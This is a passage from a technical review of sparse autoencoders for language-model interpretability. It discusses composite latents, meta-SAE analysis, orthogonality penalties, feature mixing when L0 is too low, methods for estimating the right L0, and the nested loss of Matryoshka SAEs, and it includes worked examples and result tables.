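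Representing those common combinations can reduce the training loss more than representing rare features. If the dictionary already has latents for both parts, adding a composite that fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens lowers the loss by $\lambda p$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a composite that fires on 1% of tokens lowers it by 0.004, compared with the 0.0006 calculated earlier for a new latent that represents a feature of size 1 on 0.1% of tokens. A 2024 forum post, *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, had already argued that the L1 penalty may lead SAEs to represent common combinations instead of individual features.

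If width were unlimited, this process would end in the lookup table that Gao and colleagues described, with one latent for every activation and an L0 of 1. Such a dictionary would give no evidence that the model represents colour or shape. Individual features become harder to detect well before that point. In the nine-latent dictionary, the best single detector of blue fires only on blue objects of one shape, such as blue squares. If the shapes are equally common, it has perfect precision but a recall of one third, for an F1 score of 0.5. Its automated interpretability score could still be perfect, because "blue square" describes exactly when it fires.

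### What the extra latents of a wider SAE represent

The extra latents of a wider SAE may represent features that a narrower SAE missed or recombine features that it already had. Leask and colleagues developed two methods to tell these cases apart and applied them mainly to SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304.

The first method, SAE stitching, copies a latent from the wider SAE into the narrower one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent adds information that the narrower SAE lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it novel. If the error rises, the combined SAE represents the same information twice, and they call it a reconstruction latent. Testing every combination of latents would take too much compute, so they classify latents by decoder direction. On GPT-2, a latent counts as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent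 in the narrower SAE is below 0.7. One novel latent fires on "make sure", and its similarity to the nearest latents in the narrower SAE is about 0.3.

Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 (about 43%) were novel compared with the SAE of 768 latents. Adding these novel latents to the narrower SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, about half of the difference in error between the two SAEs. Random variation between training runs probably explains few of the novel latents, since 94% of latents had a match above the threshold when Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, report that a smaller share of latents, one third, are novel when the width doubles.

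The other latents cover information that the narrower SAE already captured. When Leask and colleagues replaced latents in the narrower SAE with corresponding groups of these, L0 almost always fell. Some of these latents came from a simple split of one general latent. Others closely resembled several of the narrower SAE's latents at once, as a composite would.

The second method uses a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE, to split such latents into their parts. Leask and colleagues trained one with 2,304 latents on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It used four latents per direction on average and explained 55% of the variance. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. The rugby latent included sports, words that start with R, and references to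 Ireland. They also gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it to pick that latent out of five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing.

The meta-SAE's directions resembled the latents of a narrower SAE. When Leask and colleagues replaced each direction with the most similar one from an ordinary SAE about as wide as the meta-SAE, then retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. A wide SAE's latents are therefore largely combinations of a narrow SAE's latents.

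This is weaker evidence for composition in the strict sense. Einstein was always a scientist and his name always starts with E, so these features do not vary independently of him. First-letter absorption would also produce the capital-E part. A meta-SAE tests whether a decoder direction is a sum of a few shared directions, and both absorption and composition create such sums. The 55% would also be easier to interpret if it could be compared with the figure for a dictionary known to have no composites, but no such figure is available for a language model.

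### Keeping decoder directions apart

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, try to prevent composites by adding a penalty on similar decoder directions to a BatchTopK SAE. At each training step they divide the latents at random into $K$ chunks and add a multiple of

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{i \in C_k}\Big(\max_{j \in C_k,\, j \neq i}\cos(d_i, d_j)\Big)^2$$

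where $C_k$ is a chunk and $d_i$ is a decoder direction. In the example of colours and shapes, the six separate directions are at right angles, so the penalty is 0. Each of the nine composites has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the others that share its colour or shape, which gives a penalty of 0.25. Comparing latents only within chunks keeps the computation affordable. A version that applied the penalty at every fifth step took 4% to 11% longer to train than BatchTopK, depending on the number of chunks.

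Korznikov and colleagues measure composition with a meta-SAE that uses four latents per direction. The composition rate is the share of the decoder's variance that it explains, so lower is better. These are the results at layer 20 of two models, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 70:

| Model | Design | Explained variance | Composition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 0.784 | 0.527 |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.490 |
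| Gemma 2 2B | OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.340 |
| Llama 3 8B | ReLU | 0.704 | 0.413 |
| Llama 3 8B | BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.461 |
| Llama 3 8B | OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.316 |

OrtSAE's penalty reduced the composition rate by about 31% on both models, while explained variance fell by only 0.007. At layer 12 of Gemma, where the composition rate fell by 15%, the OrtSAE reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 0.0786, compared with 0.0779 for BatchTopK. Matryoshka SAEs had composition rates similar to OrtSAE's but reconstructed less well.

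OrtSAE's low composition rate is partly a result of its directions being nearly orthogonal. A few shared directions can't reconstruct nearly orthogonal ones well, whatever they represent, so random directions should also have a low composition rate. The OrtSAE comparison has no dictionary of random directions as a control. This omission matters in practice because the SAEs with frozen random parts, which nearly matched trained ones on automated interpretability, also did well on other measures. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that they explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for fully trained SAEs, and scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL.

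Downstream scores are a more independent check, and they improved less. OrtSAE beat BatchTopK on spurious correlation removal (0.322 against 0.308 on Gemma and 0.151 against 0.103 on Llama), but it scored about the same on automated interpretability, sparse probing and RAVEL. The individual examples again look like hierarchies. A BatchTopK latent for the word "Queen" broke down into an OrtSAE latent for "Queen" and another for royal titles, but "Queen" is itself a royal title. OrtSAE may therefore mainly reduce absorption, which it cut by more than half on both models.

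A uniform penalty also pushes apart related features that the language model may store in similar directions. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) applies a broader version to a TopK SAE, penalising the squared overlap between every pair of directions. *MetaSAEs* (2026) instead trains a meta-SAE alongside the main SAE and penalises directions that the meta-SAE can reconstruct from a few parts. This should catch composites of many features better than OrtSAE does. For example, OrtSAE barely penalises a latent that combines nine features equally, because its cosine similarity with each is only 0.33. *C²R* uses decoder similarity only to decide which latents to target, and scales the penalty by how strongly they activate.

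### How the designs compare

There is little evidence on whether TopK, JumpReLU, Gated or ReLU SAEs differ in how many composites they form. Leask and colleagues did not compare designs, and Korznikov and colleagues tested only two of the standard ones, ReLU and BatchTopK. ReLU had a higher composition rate than BatchTopK on Gemma but a lower one on Llama, so the weaker incentive to merge features under L1 did not consistently lower the rate.

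In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) cover more designs, but they measure how well a description fits a latent, which is only indirectly related to composition. They evaluated more than 600 SAEs and grouped latents by dominance, a latent's average share of the total activation on a token. As in automated interpretability, a language model describes each latent, but it then uses the description to rank three new texts by activation (high, medium and low). The score is the share of rankings that are entirely correct, and guessing would give 17%.

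The test is meant to expose latents with several meanings. A latent might fire on mentions of both Socrates and Los Angeles while its description covers only Socrates. Random texts would rarely mention either, so the description could get a perfect score on a test that checks only whether the latent fires. Zhang and Wang found that the most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8% and the rest 64.1%.

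| Design | Most dominant quarter | Least dominant quarter | Most dominant quarter minus average of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 60.5 | 62.1 | −1.1 |
| P-anneal | 67.1 | 72.3 | −3.2 |
| Gated | 60.8 | 60.6 | +1.7 |
| TopK | 59.2 | 64.6 | −5.1 |
| JumpReLU | 58.7 | 58.0 | +1.1 |
| BatchTopK | 61.5 | 69.9 | −5.9 |
| Matryoshka | 61.6 | 66.5 | −4.0 |

Dominant latents scored between 58.7 and 61.6 in every design except p-anneal, so the larger gaps for TopK and BatchTopK do not mean that their dominant latents are much worse. BatchTopK has the largest gap because its other latents scored higher than those of ReLU.

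Zhang and Wang did not match L0 across designs, and they warn that better matching could reverse some of these patterns. JumpReLU SAEs with the default settings had a median L0 of 691. On synthetic data with known concepts and controlled sparsity, dominant latents were significantly less specific to one concept in all 15 JumpReLU SAEs, but in only 3 of 15 Gated SAEs. This is the closest available evidence on composition in those two designs, and it favours Gated, but the data had only 128 concepts.

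Dominant latents were also more likely to have near-duplicate decoder directions. Zhang and Wang attribute some of this duplication to feature sharding, in which several latents write the same direction but each fires only in its own context. In a TopK SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but they fired 316 and 57 times and fired together on only 7 tokens. Adding either direction to the model's activations raised the model's score for the same next word by a similar amount.

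A sharded latent fires only on a combination of features, but its decoder direction represents just one of them. For example, a latent might fire only on colours in one kind of context but add only the colour direction. A meta-SAE can't detect this because it uses only decoder directions, so a low composition rate does not rule out sharding. Among pairs of latents with similar decoder directions, 21.5% fired on largely separate tokens, so sharding may be fairly common.

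### When the model itself uses the combination

Some combinations of features are features themselves. "Famous German scientist" fits many people, so a language model needs a more specific feature to recall where Einstein was born. A latent for Einstein would then match the model better than a set of general latents, and a penalty that split it up would make the dictionary worse. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a single correct set of units exists, and they recommend trying several dictionary widths for each task.

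To distinguish the two cases, researchers could subtract the colour and shape directions from a "blue square" latent and test whether the remainder affects the model's output. If it has no effect, the latent is only a sum of its parts at that layer, but if it has one, the model has a further feature for the combination. Chanin and colleagues used a similar intervention on the "short" latent, which had absorbed the first-letter direction. The test would depend on having the right directions for the parts, which are easier to find for spelling than for most concepts.

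Stability across SAE widths is a second, weaker sign that a latent is a feature of the model, since a composite that exists only because of the sparsity objective should appear at some widths and not others. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* reports that wider SAEs on two embedding models recovered a growing set of stable features, which is some evidence that an atomic set exists. However, a very common combination of features could also be stable, because every sufficiently wide SAE would benefit from giving it a latent. A real feature may also be missing from some SAEs. Zhang and Wang cite work by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained from different random starting points shared only 30% of their latents.

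## Latents that mix correlated features when L0 is too low

When an SAE has too few latents or too low an L0, some active features have no latent to represent them, and the latents that fire pick up part of those features. Researchers call this feature mixing, or hedging. It makes the reconstruction more accurate, so SAEs that do it score better on the sparsity–fidelity frontier.

### Why part of one feature ends up in another's latent

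Suppose a language model has two features at right angles, each of size 1 when active, and the SAE has a latent only for feature 1. That latent fires whenever feature 1 is active, and training may add $\varepsilon$ times feature 2's direction to its decoder direction. The decoder's constant term can also contain a fixed amount $b$ of feature 2. The squared error along feature 2 is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x_2 - b - \varepsilon x_1)^2\big]$$

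where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 when their features are active and 0 otherwise. On tokens without feature 1, the SAE outputs $b$ along feature 2, and the best $b$ is the share of those tokens on which feature 2 is active. On tokens with feature 1 it outputs $b + \varepsilon$, and the best total is again the share on which feature 2 is active. The difference gives

$$\varepsilon = P(2 \text{ active} \mid 1 \text{ active}) - P(2 \text{ active} \mid 1 \text{ inactive})$$

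The sign of $\varepsilon$ therefore matches the sign of the correlation. For example, suppose feature 1 is active half the time, and feature 2 is active on 60% of tokens with feature 1 and 20% of those without. The best $\varepsilon$ is 0.4. Without mixing, the SAE does best by outputting feature 2's average, 0.4, everywhere, which leaves an error of 0.24. With mixing, the error is 0.24 on half the tokens and 0.16 on the other half, or 0.20 overall. Mixing doesn't change L0, because the latent fires on the same tokens. Requiring decoder columns to have length one doesn't prevent mixing either, because the latent can fire slightly more strongly to compensate.

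### SAEs with too few latents

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained single-latent SAEs on two synthetic features. Feature 1 was active on 25% of inputs, and they varied how feature 2 depended on feature 1. The fourth column gives the values from the formula above.

| Relation | Feature 2 active when 1 is active | Feature 2 active when 1 is inactive | Best $\varepsilon$ | What the latent learned |
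|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | 0 | Feature 1 alone |
| Hierarchy (2 implies 1) | 20% | 0% | 0.2 | Feature 1 plus about a quarter as much of feature 2 |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | 0.1 | Some of feature 2 under a weak L1 penalty, none under a strong one |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | −0.1 | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 |

In the independent case, the constant term contained feature 2 at a size of 0.2, as the formula for $b$ predicts. In the hierarchical case, the latent contained slightly more of feature 2 than predicted, probably because the encoder mixed the features too. If the encoder and decoder share weights and there is no constant term, the best ratio is 0.24.

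A strong L1 penalty keeps feature 2 out of the latent for feature 1 only when the two features are positively correlated and feature 2 sometimes occurs alone. In that case, a latent that includes part of feature 2 also fires on tokens that contain only feature 2, which raises the penalty. In a hierarchy where feature 2 occurs only with feature 1, there are no such tokens. When the correlation is negative, the latent includes a negative component of feature 2, which never makes it fire more often.

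When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE two latents, it recovered both correlated features perfectly, even with the weak penalty. Mixing, which the reconstruction error causes, therefore worsens as the dictionary shrinks. Absorption comes from the sparsity objective instead and worsens as the dictionary grows. Matryoshka SAEs are at particular risk of mixing because their inner levels are small dictionaries.

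To measure mixing in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unmodified copy. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, its decoder direction should lose that part. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, minus the movement along random directions. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, this score was far higher for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than for wider ones, but still above zero at 65,536. In one case they added a single latent, which learned to fire on code that loads style sheets into web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for the same purpose.

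L0 had only a minor effect on this score, but the method detects only mixing that new latents can undo. If the SAE mixes features because too few latents can fire at once, adding 64 latents under the same L0 limit would not undo the mixing, so the score probably misses most of the mixing that a low L0 causes.

### A low L0 has the same effect

A feature can have its own latent and still go unrepresented on a particular token. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) explains that a latent in a TopK SAE can stop firing because other latents outrank it, even though the evidence for its feature is still present. On such tokens, the latents that do fire can lower the error by containing part of the missing feature, just as they could if the SAE had no latent for it.

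Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this on synthetic data, where they could count the active features. They call the average number per input the true L0. Their smallest experiment had five orthogonal features, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. Feature 0 had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the others, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned every feature exactly. When they started an SAE from the correct dictionary and trained it at an L0 of 1.8, the latents for features 1 to 4 each mixed in some of feature 0, but none of each other's features.

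With a correlation of −0.4, the same latents included a negative component of feature 0. They stayed correct when there was no correlation. Mixing increased as the correlation got stronger and as L0 got further from its true value, and below an L0 of 1.7 the latents barely resembled the features. Mixing also occurred when the features overlapped slightly, as they do in superposition.

Negative mixing could affect many latents in a language model, because most concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that includes a negative component of a Harry Potter feature. They suspect such mixing contributes to the poor results of steering, in which researchers add a latent's direction to the model's activations. The added direction would include components of many unrelated features, some of them negative, and the negative of a feature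 may not correspond to any concept.

### When the correct dictionary has the larger error

The larger experiment had 50 features in 100 dimensions. The most frequent feature was active on 34.5% of inputs and the least frequent on 5%. The features were randomly correlated, and the true L0 was 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents at L0s of 5, 11 and 18. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned all 50 features. At 5, every latent mixed several features, and the latents for frequent features were the worst. At 18, some latents were wrong but many were correct.

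They also built an SAE by hand with the correct feature directions and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the SAE trained at that L0. An error of about 4.88 is expected because the correct dictionary has to leave out about six of the eleven active features, and it drops the smallest, whose squared sizes average about 0.8. The trained SAE has a lower error because it partly reconstructs those six by including them in latents that fire for other features.

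On a frontier plot, the correct dictionary therefore scores worse than the trained one at every L0 below 11. *The sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, a forum post that accompanies the paper, shows the extreme case of an L0 of 1, where the trained SAE still reconstructs better even though its latents bear almost no relation to the true features.

Too high an L0 damages latents in a different way. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, an earlier post, used 20 features with a true L0 of 5. At an L0 of 4, the SAE mixed the most widely correlated feature into all the other latents. At 6, a few latents were slightly wrong, and at 8 most were badly wrong, but with no systematic mixing. When more latents than features are active, many different dictionaries reconstruct the input perfectly, and the loss does not favour the correct one. Too high an L0 mainly harmed latents for rare features,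 while too low an L0 mainly harmed latents for frequent ones.

The same post describes a loss that adds the error at an L0 of 4 to the error at an L0 of 8. With equal weights, the SAE still mixed features, but with a weight of 20 on the higher L0, it learned them exactly. Multi-TopK also combines errors at two L0 values, but it gives the error at the larger one a weight of only one eighth, so it probably protects less against mixing.

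An SAE that starts with too low an L0 may not recover even if L0 is raised later. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained two SAEs on the 50-feature data, one starting at an L0 of 2 and the other at 20, and moved both steadily to 11 over 25,000 steps. After another 5,000 steps at 11, the SAE that started at 20 had learned the correct features, while the one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents. They suggest that the mixed dictionary is a local minimum, which is plausible, but 5,000 steps may have been too few. Either way, lowering L0 during training is safer than raising it.

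### What the two theorems prove

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove two theorems about this pressure. Both assume that features have length one and are at right angles, the encoder and decoder share weights, and there are no constant terms.

The first theorem covers two features and two latents, only one of which can fire at a time. In the worked example, feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 40%. The correct dictionary can't represent both features at once, so its expected error is 0.4. If the first latent is instead a 60:40 mixture of the two features, the error is about 0.154. But the example keeps the second latent fixed at feature 2. If that latent could also change, a dictionary with one latent for feature 1 and another for the pair would reconstruct every input perfectly. The best dictionary in this example therefore has a composite latent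 (or an absorbed one, since feature 2 never occurs alone), so a low L0 can produce these defects as well as mixing.

The second theorem covers any number of features in a TopK SAE. Let $A$ be the event that latent $i$ fires, feature $j$ is active, and latent $j$ misses the cut. If latent $i$ takes in a small amount $\varepsilon$ of feature $j$, the expected error changes at the rate

$$\left.\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$$

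where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the sizes of the two features. The rate is negative whenever $A$ can happen, so the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum. On tokens where latent $j$ does fire or feature $j$ is absent, the mixing adds error, but only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. For example, suppose both features have size 1, $A$ happens on 10% of tokens, and feature $i$ occurs without feature $j$ on another 40%. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first group lowers the average error by about 0.020 and the second raises it by only 0.004.

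The theorem does not fully explain the experiments. Feature sizes are positive, so the formula always gives positive mixing, even for independent features that sometimes occur together. But the trained SAEs did not mix features when the correlation was zero, and mixed them negatively when it was negative. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso remark that the correlation determines the sign of the mixing, but that does not follow from their formula. The mismatch is probably because the trained SAEs have a constant term, which can supply the average amount of a missing feature. Mixing that feature into a latent then helps only to the extent that its average amount differs between tokens where the latent fires and tokens where it doesn't, as in the two-feature calculation at the start of this section.

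The second theorem may also apply more widely than its authors suggest. Its condition holds if any input has more than $K$ active features, which can happen even when $K$ equals the true L0, because L0 is an average. If five independent features are each active on 40% of inputs, more than two are active on 32% of inputs. A TopK SAE with $K = 2$ has to leave out at least one feature on each of those inputs, while BatchTopK can use more latents on them and fewer on others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK SAEs, but expected their BatchTopK results to apply to TopK as well. By this argument, a TopK SAE could mix correlated features even at the true L0. *SoftSAE* (2026) also notes that the number of relevant factors varies between inputs, and trains an SAE to choose the number of active latents for each one.

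### Estimating the right L0 from the decoder

Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing that doesn't require it. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their decoder directions should be more alike. Their measure is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the $h$ latents:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \big|\cos(d_i, d_j)\big|$$

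where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. If two latents for unrelated features each have a component of 0.3 along a third feature, their cosine similarity is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, compared with 0 without mixing.

In the 50-feature experiment, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11, and it was still lowest near 11 when the 50 features shared a 40-dimensional space. With only 25 latents, the minimum was near 7.6, the average number active among the 25 most frequent features. A narrower SAE therefore needs a lower L0. Even at 7.6, the narrow SAE mixed in some of the 25 features for which it had no latents.

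The measure has several weaknesses on real models:

- Composite latents such as "blue square" and "blue circle" also have similar directions, and so do latents for related features that the model itself stores close together.
- Several latents may cover one feature that varies continuously along a curve. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) looked for such groups in Gemma Scope SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Nearest neighbours were more alike than random directions would be, but few latents had extremely close ones. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.97.
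- Random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B already have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.017, so mixing has to show up as a change on top of that.
- A good decoder direction does not guarantee that the latent fires. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a latent can have the right direction and almost never win a place among the top $k$.

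Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low, alongside downstream tests where those exist. They also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training to minimise $c_{\text{dec}}$. This worked well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

### Sweeps on Gemma and Llama

To find the right L0 for real models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents at many L0s, on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. They compared $c_{\text{dec}}$ with the average F1 score on more than 100 sparse probing tasks. On Llama, the $c_{\text{dec}}$ curve had a clear minimum, as it did on synthetic data. On Gemma, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a long range of higher L0s. In both models, the elbow (the point just before the sharp rise) was at an L0 of about 200,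 and probing scores peaked there too. At layer 12 of Gemma, they estimated the right L0 to be about 200 to 250. Most open SAEs they found in a public library had an L0 below 100.

The agreement between the two measures is good evidence that very low L0s produce worse latents, but weaker evidence that 200 is the right L0. In the synthetic data, the minimum of $c_{\text{dec}}$ marked the true L0, while on Gemma layer 5 the researchers had to use the elbow because the minimum was somewhere in the flat range. Probing scores can also rise with L0 for reasons other than reduced mixing. A latent that fires on more tokens misses fewer cases of its concept, and low L0 tends to reduce recall, as with the first-letter latents.

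Other tests favour other values of L0. In the absorption study, the latents for first letters worked best at L0s below 200, for both detecting and editing the letter. That study used Gemma Scope SAEs with other widths and only one or a few latents for each letter, so its results don't directly contradict the probing peak. But if each layer and width had a single correct L0, different tests should roughly agree on it. There is also reason for caution about any one score, because Chanin's audit of SAEBench found that scores for the same SAE vary more between random seeds than researchers had assumed. However, the probing tasks here came from a different benchmark, and the sweeps used three SAEs at each L0.

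### JumpReLU and BatchTopK at high L0

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU SAEs, each trained on a billion tokens. At low L0, both had high $c_{\text{dec}}$ and poor probing scores. Above the elbow, they differed. $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest near an L0 of 200 for BatchTopK and between 250 and 300 for JumpReLU. At higher L0s, it rose much less for JumpReLU, which also did much better at probing.

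The proposed explanation is that JumpReLU has a separate threshold for each latent, while a trained BatchTopK SAE has one for all of them. If L0 is too high on average, some latents may still fire too rarely while others fire far too often. BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 750 show a sign of this. Most projections of activations onto their decoder directions were closer to zero than at an L0 of 200, which suggests less mixing, but a second group of projections was very large. JumpReLU can correct for such differences by raising some thresholds and lowering others, and its thresholds varied more as L0 rose.

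This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the thresholds, because the two designs also had different training losses. The JumpReLU SAEs used a version from Anthropic, in which the sparsity penalty is the tanh of a multiple of each activation and its gradients reach all the weights, not just the thresholds. In BatchTopK, the threshold receives no gradient. A cleaner test would be to train JumpReLU SAEs with the same loss and a single shared threshold.

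On the synthetic data, JumpReLU SAEs ended near the true L0 of 11 for a wide range of penalty coefficients. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso credit the training method, but the data probably helped. Every feature had a size close to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.15, so any threshold between the noise near 0 and about 0.6 lets the same features through. Feature sizes in a language model probably vary much more, so they may leave no such gap.

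### Does a language model have a true L0?

The argument assumes that an activation is a sum of a definite number of features with fixed, nearly orthogonal directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they did not study nonlinear features. If a model represents some features weakly on most tokens, as it may do with the dense signals, the number of active features depends on how weak a feature can be and still count as active. Even in the linear case, if two features always occur together, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

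In the comments on *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a reader asked what the goal should be if a model has a nearly endless supply of ever rarer features. An author replied that width and L0 are separate settings, since only a limited number of features are active on any input, however many exist. But width still affects the right L0, as the 25-latent experiment showed. A wide SAE can also use composite latents to represent the same input with fewer active units, which lowers the L0 it needs.

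One earlier result only partly fits the theory. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that, for reconstruction with 10 active latents, a dictionary trained at an L0 of about 100 worked better than one trained at 10. This is consistent with a low L0 making the dictionary worse. But in the synthetic experiments, the dictionary trained at low L0 was better at reconstruction and worse only at matching the features. Real SAEs trained at very low L0 may therefore also have ordinary training problems that mixing does not explain, such as dead latents or an encoder that selects the wrong latents.

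### Which frontier comparisons are in doubt

If the true L0 of these layers is around 200, most of the frontier comparisons in the papers that introduced the newer encoders used lower L0s. Bussmann and colleagues, for example, reported BatchTopK's advantage at L0s of 16, 32 and 64. In that range, a design with slightly higher fidelity could have better latents, or it could be mixing features more effectively. For the same reason, a design that reaches the same fidelity with half as many active latents isn't necessarily better. If a researcher uses that gain to lower L0, the latents may get worse.

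However, the synthetic experiments compare a trained SAE with a hand-built correct one, not two trained designs. All of the designs minimise squared error and so have the same incentive to mix features, which means a difference between two designs' curves reflects mixing only if one design mixes more. One indication that this happens is that, on Gemma, Chanin and colleagues' hedging study found more mixing in BatchTopK SAEs than in ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, perhaps because the L1 penalty discourages positive mixing. But the study measured mixing caused by missing latents, not by a low L0, and the ReLU SAEs have the worst absorption scores, so the result doesn't show that they have better latents overall.

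Fidelity comparisons are safer in some cases. Removing shrinkage and choosing better latents from a fixed dictionary both improve fidelity without changing the decoder directions, so the gain can't come from mixing features. Fidelity is also more trustworthy near the true L0, where the correct dictionary has the lowest error. Above the true L0, many dictionaries reconstruct well, so neither fidelity nor a low L0 can be used to identify the best one. Frontier plots are still useful for detecting outright training failures, such as the Gemma-7B ReLU SAEs in which fewer than 4% of latents ever fired.

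## Matryoshka SAEs: why they reconstruct worse and what they gain

Gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs choose their active latents differently, but all are trained to reconstruct the activation from the whole dictionary. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, must also reconstruct it from smaller, nested parts of the dictionary. Noa Nabeshima proposed the design in a forum post, *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, and Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues tested it on Gemma 2 2B. Their Matryoshka SAEs explained slightly less variance than BatchTopK SAEs at the same L0, but showed far less feature absorption and did better on several downstream tests.

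### The nested loss

The latents of a Matryoshka SAE have a fixed order. Training uses several prefix sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, the last of which is the full width, and reconstructs each activation once from the first $m_1$ latents, once from the first $m_2$, and so on. The loss adds up the errors:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \big\|x - \hat{x}_m\big\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}, \qquad \hat{x}_m = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i \le m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

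Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of prefix sizes and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the AuxK loss for dead latents. The earliest latents contribute to every reconstruction, and the last ones only to the full reconstruction. Early latents therefore have to be useful without the later ones, which favours general concepts, while later latents can specialise.

For Gemma, Bussmann and colleagues fixed five prefix sizes before training: 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. They used the BatchTopK activation function, which selects the active latents once across the whole dictionary. Each smaller reconstruction uses only the selected latents within its prefix, so the smaller prefixes have no sparsity targets of their own.

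The early latents use most of the shared budget. In another SAE, with 36,864 latents and an L0 of 32, the first 2,304 latents accounted for 22 of the 32 active latents. The average latent in that group fired on about 1% of tokens, compared with 0.03% for the rest. Since a trained BatchTopK SAE uses a fixed threshold, researchers can discard the later latents and use the early ones as a smaller SAE.

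Nabeshima instead drew new prefix sizes for every batch. One of the ten was always the full width, and the other nine came from a truncated Pareto distribution, which favours short prefixes. Random sizes avoid an arbitrary choice of boundaries. When Bussmann and colleagues compared the two methods on SAEs with 16,000 latents, random prefixes performed about as well as fixed ones, but slightly worse on sparse probing and spurious correlation removal (SCR). Their main experiment used fixed sizes.

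### Why a gap in a parent latent stops paying

In the earlier example, where a parent feature fires on 30% of tokens and its child on 6%, absorption lowered L0 from 0.36 to 0.30 without changing the reconstruction.

Now suppose that the parent latent is in the first group and the child latent in the second, and that both features have size 1. Where the parent latent has a gap, the smaller reconstruction misses both features instead of only the child. Its average error doubles from 0.06 to 0.12. Chanin and colleagues write the loss in a general form in which every reconstruction has its own sparsity penalty. With a penalty of 0.4 per active latent, the totals are:

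| Solution | Error without the child latent | L0 without the child latent | Error of the full SAE | L0 of the full SAE | Ordinary loss | Nested loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.144 | 0.324 |
| Absorbed parent | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.120 | 0.336 |

Absorption gives a lower loss than separate latents in an ordinary SAE, but a higher loss in a nested one. When four smaller reconstructions include the parent latent but not the child latent, the loss advantage of separate latents grows from 0.012 to 0.12.

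BatchTopK has no sparsity penalty, so a gap instead frees a place in the budget for a latent that narrowly missed selection. If that latent is in the outermost group, it improves only the full reconstruction. Its activation is also smaller than the parent latent's, so, assuming the directions are at right angles, the improvement is smaller than the error the gap adds to each inner reconstruction.

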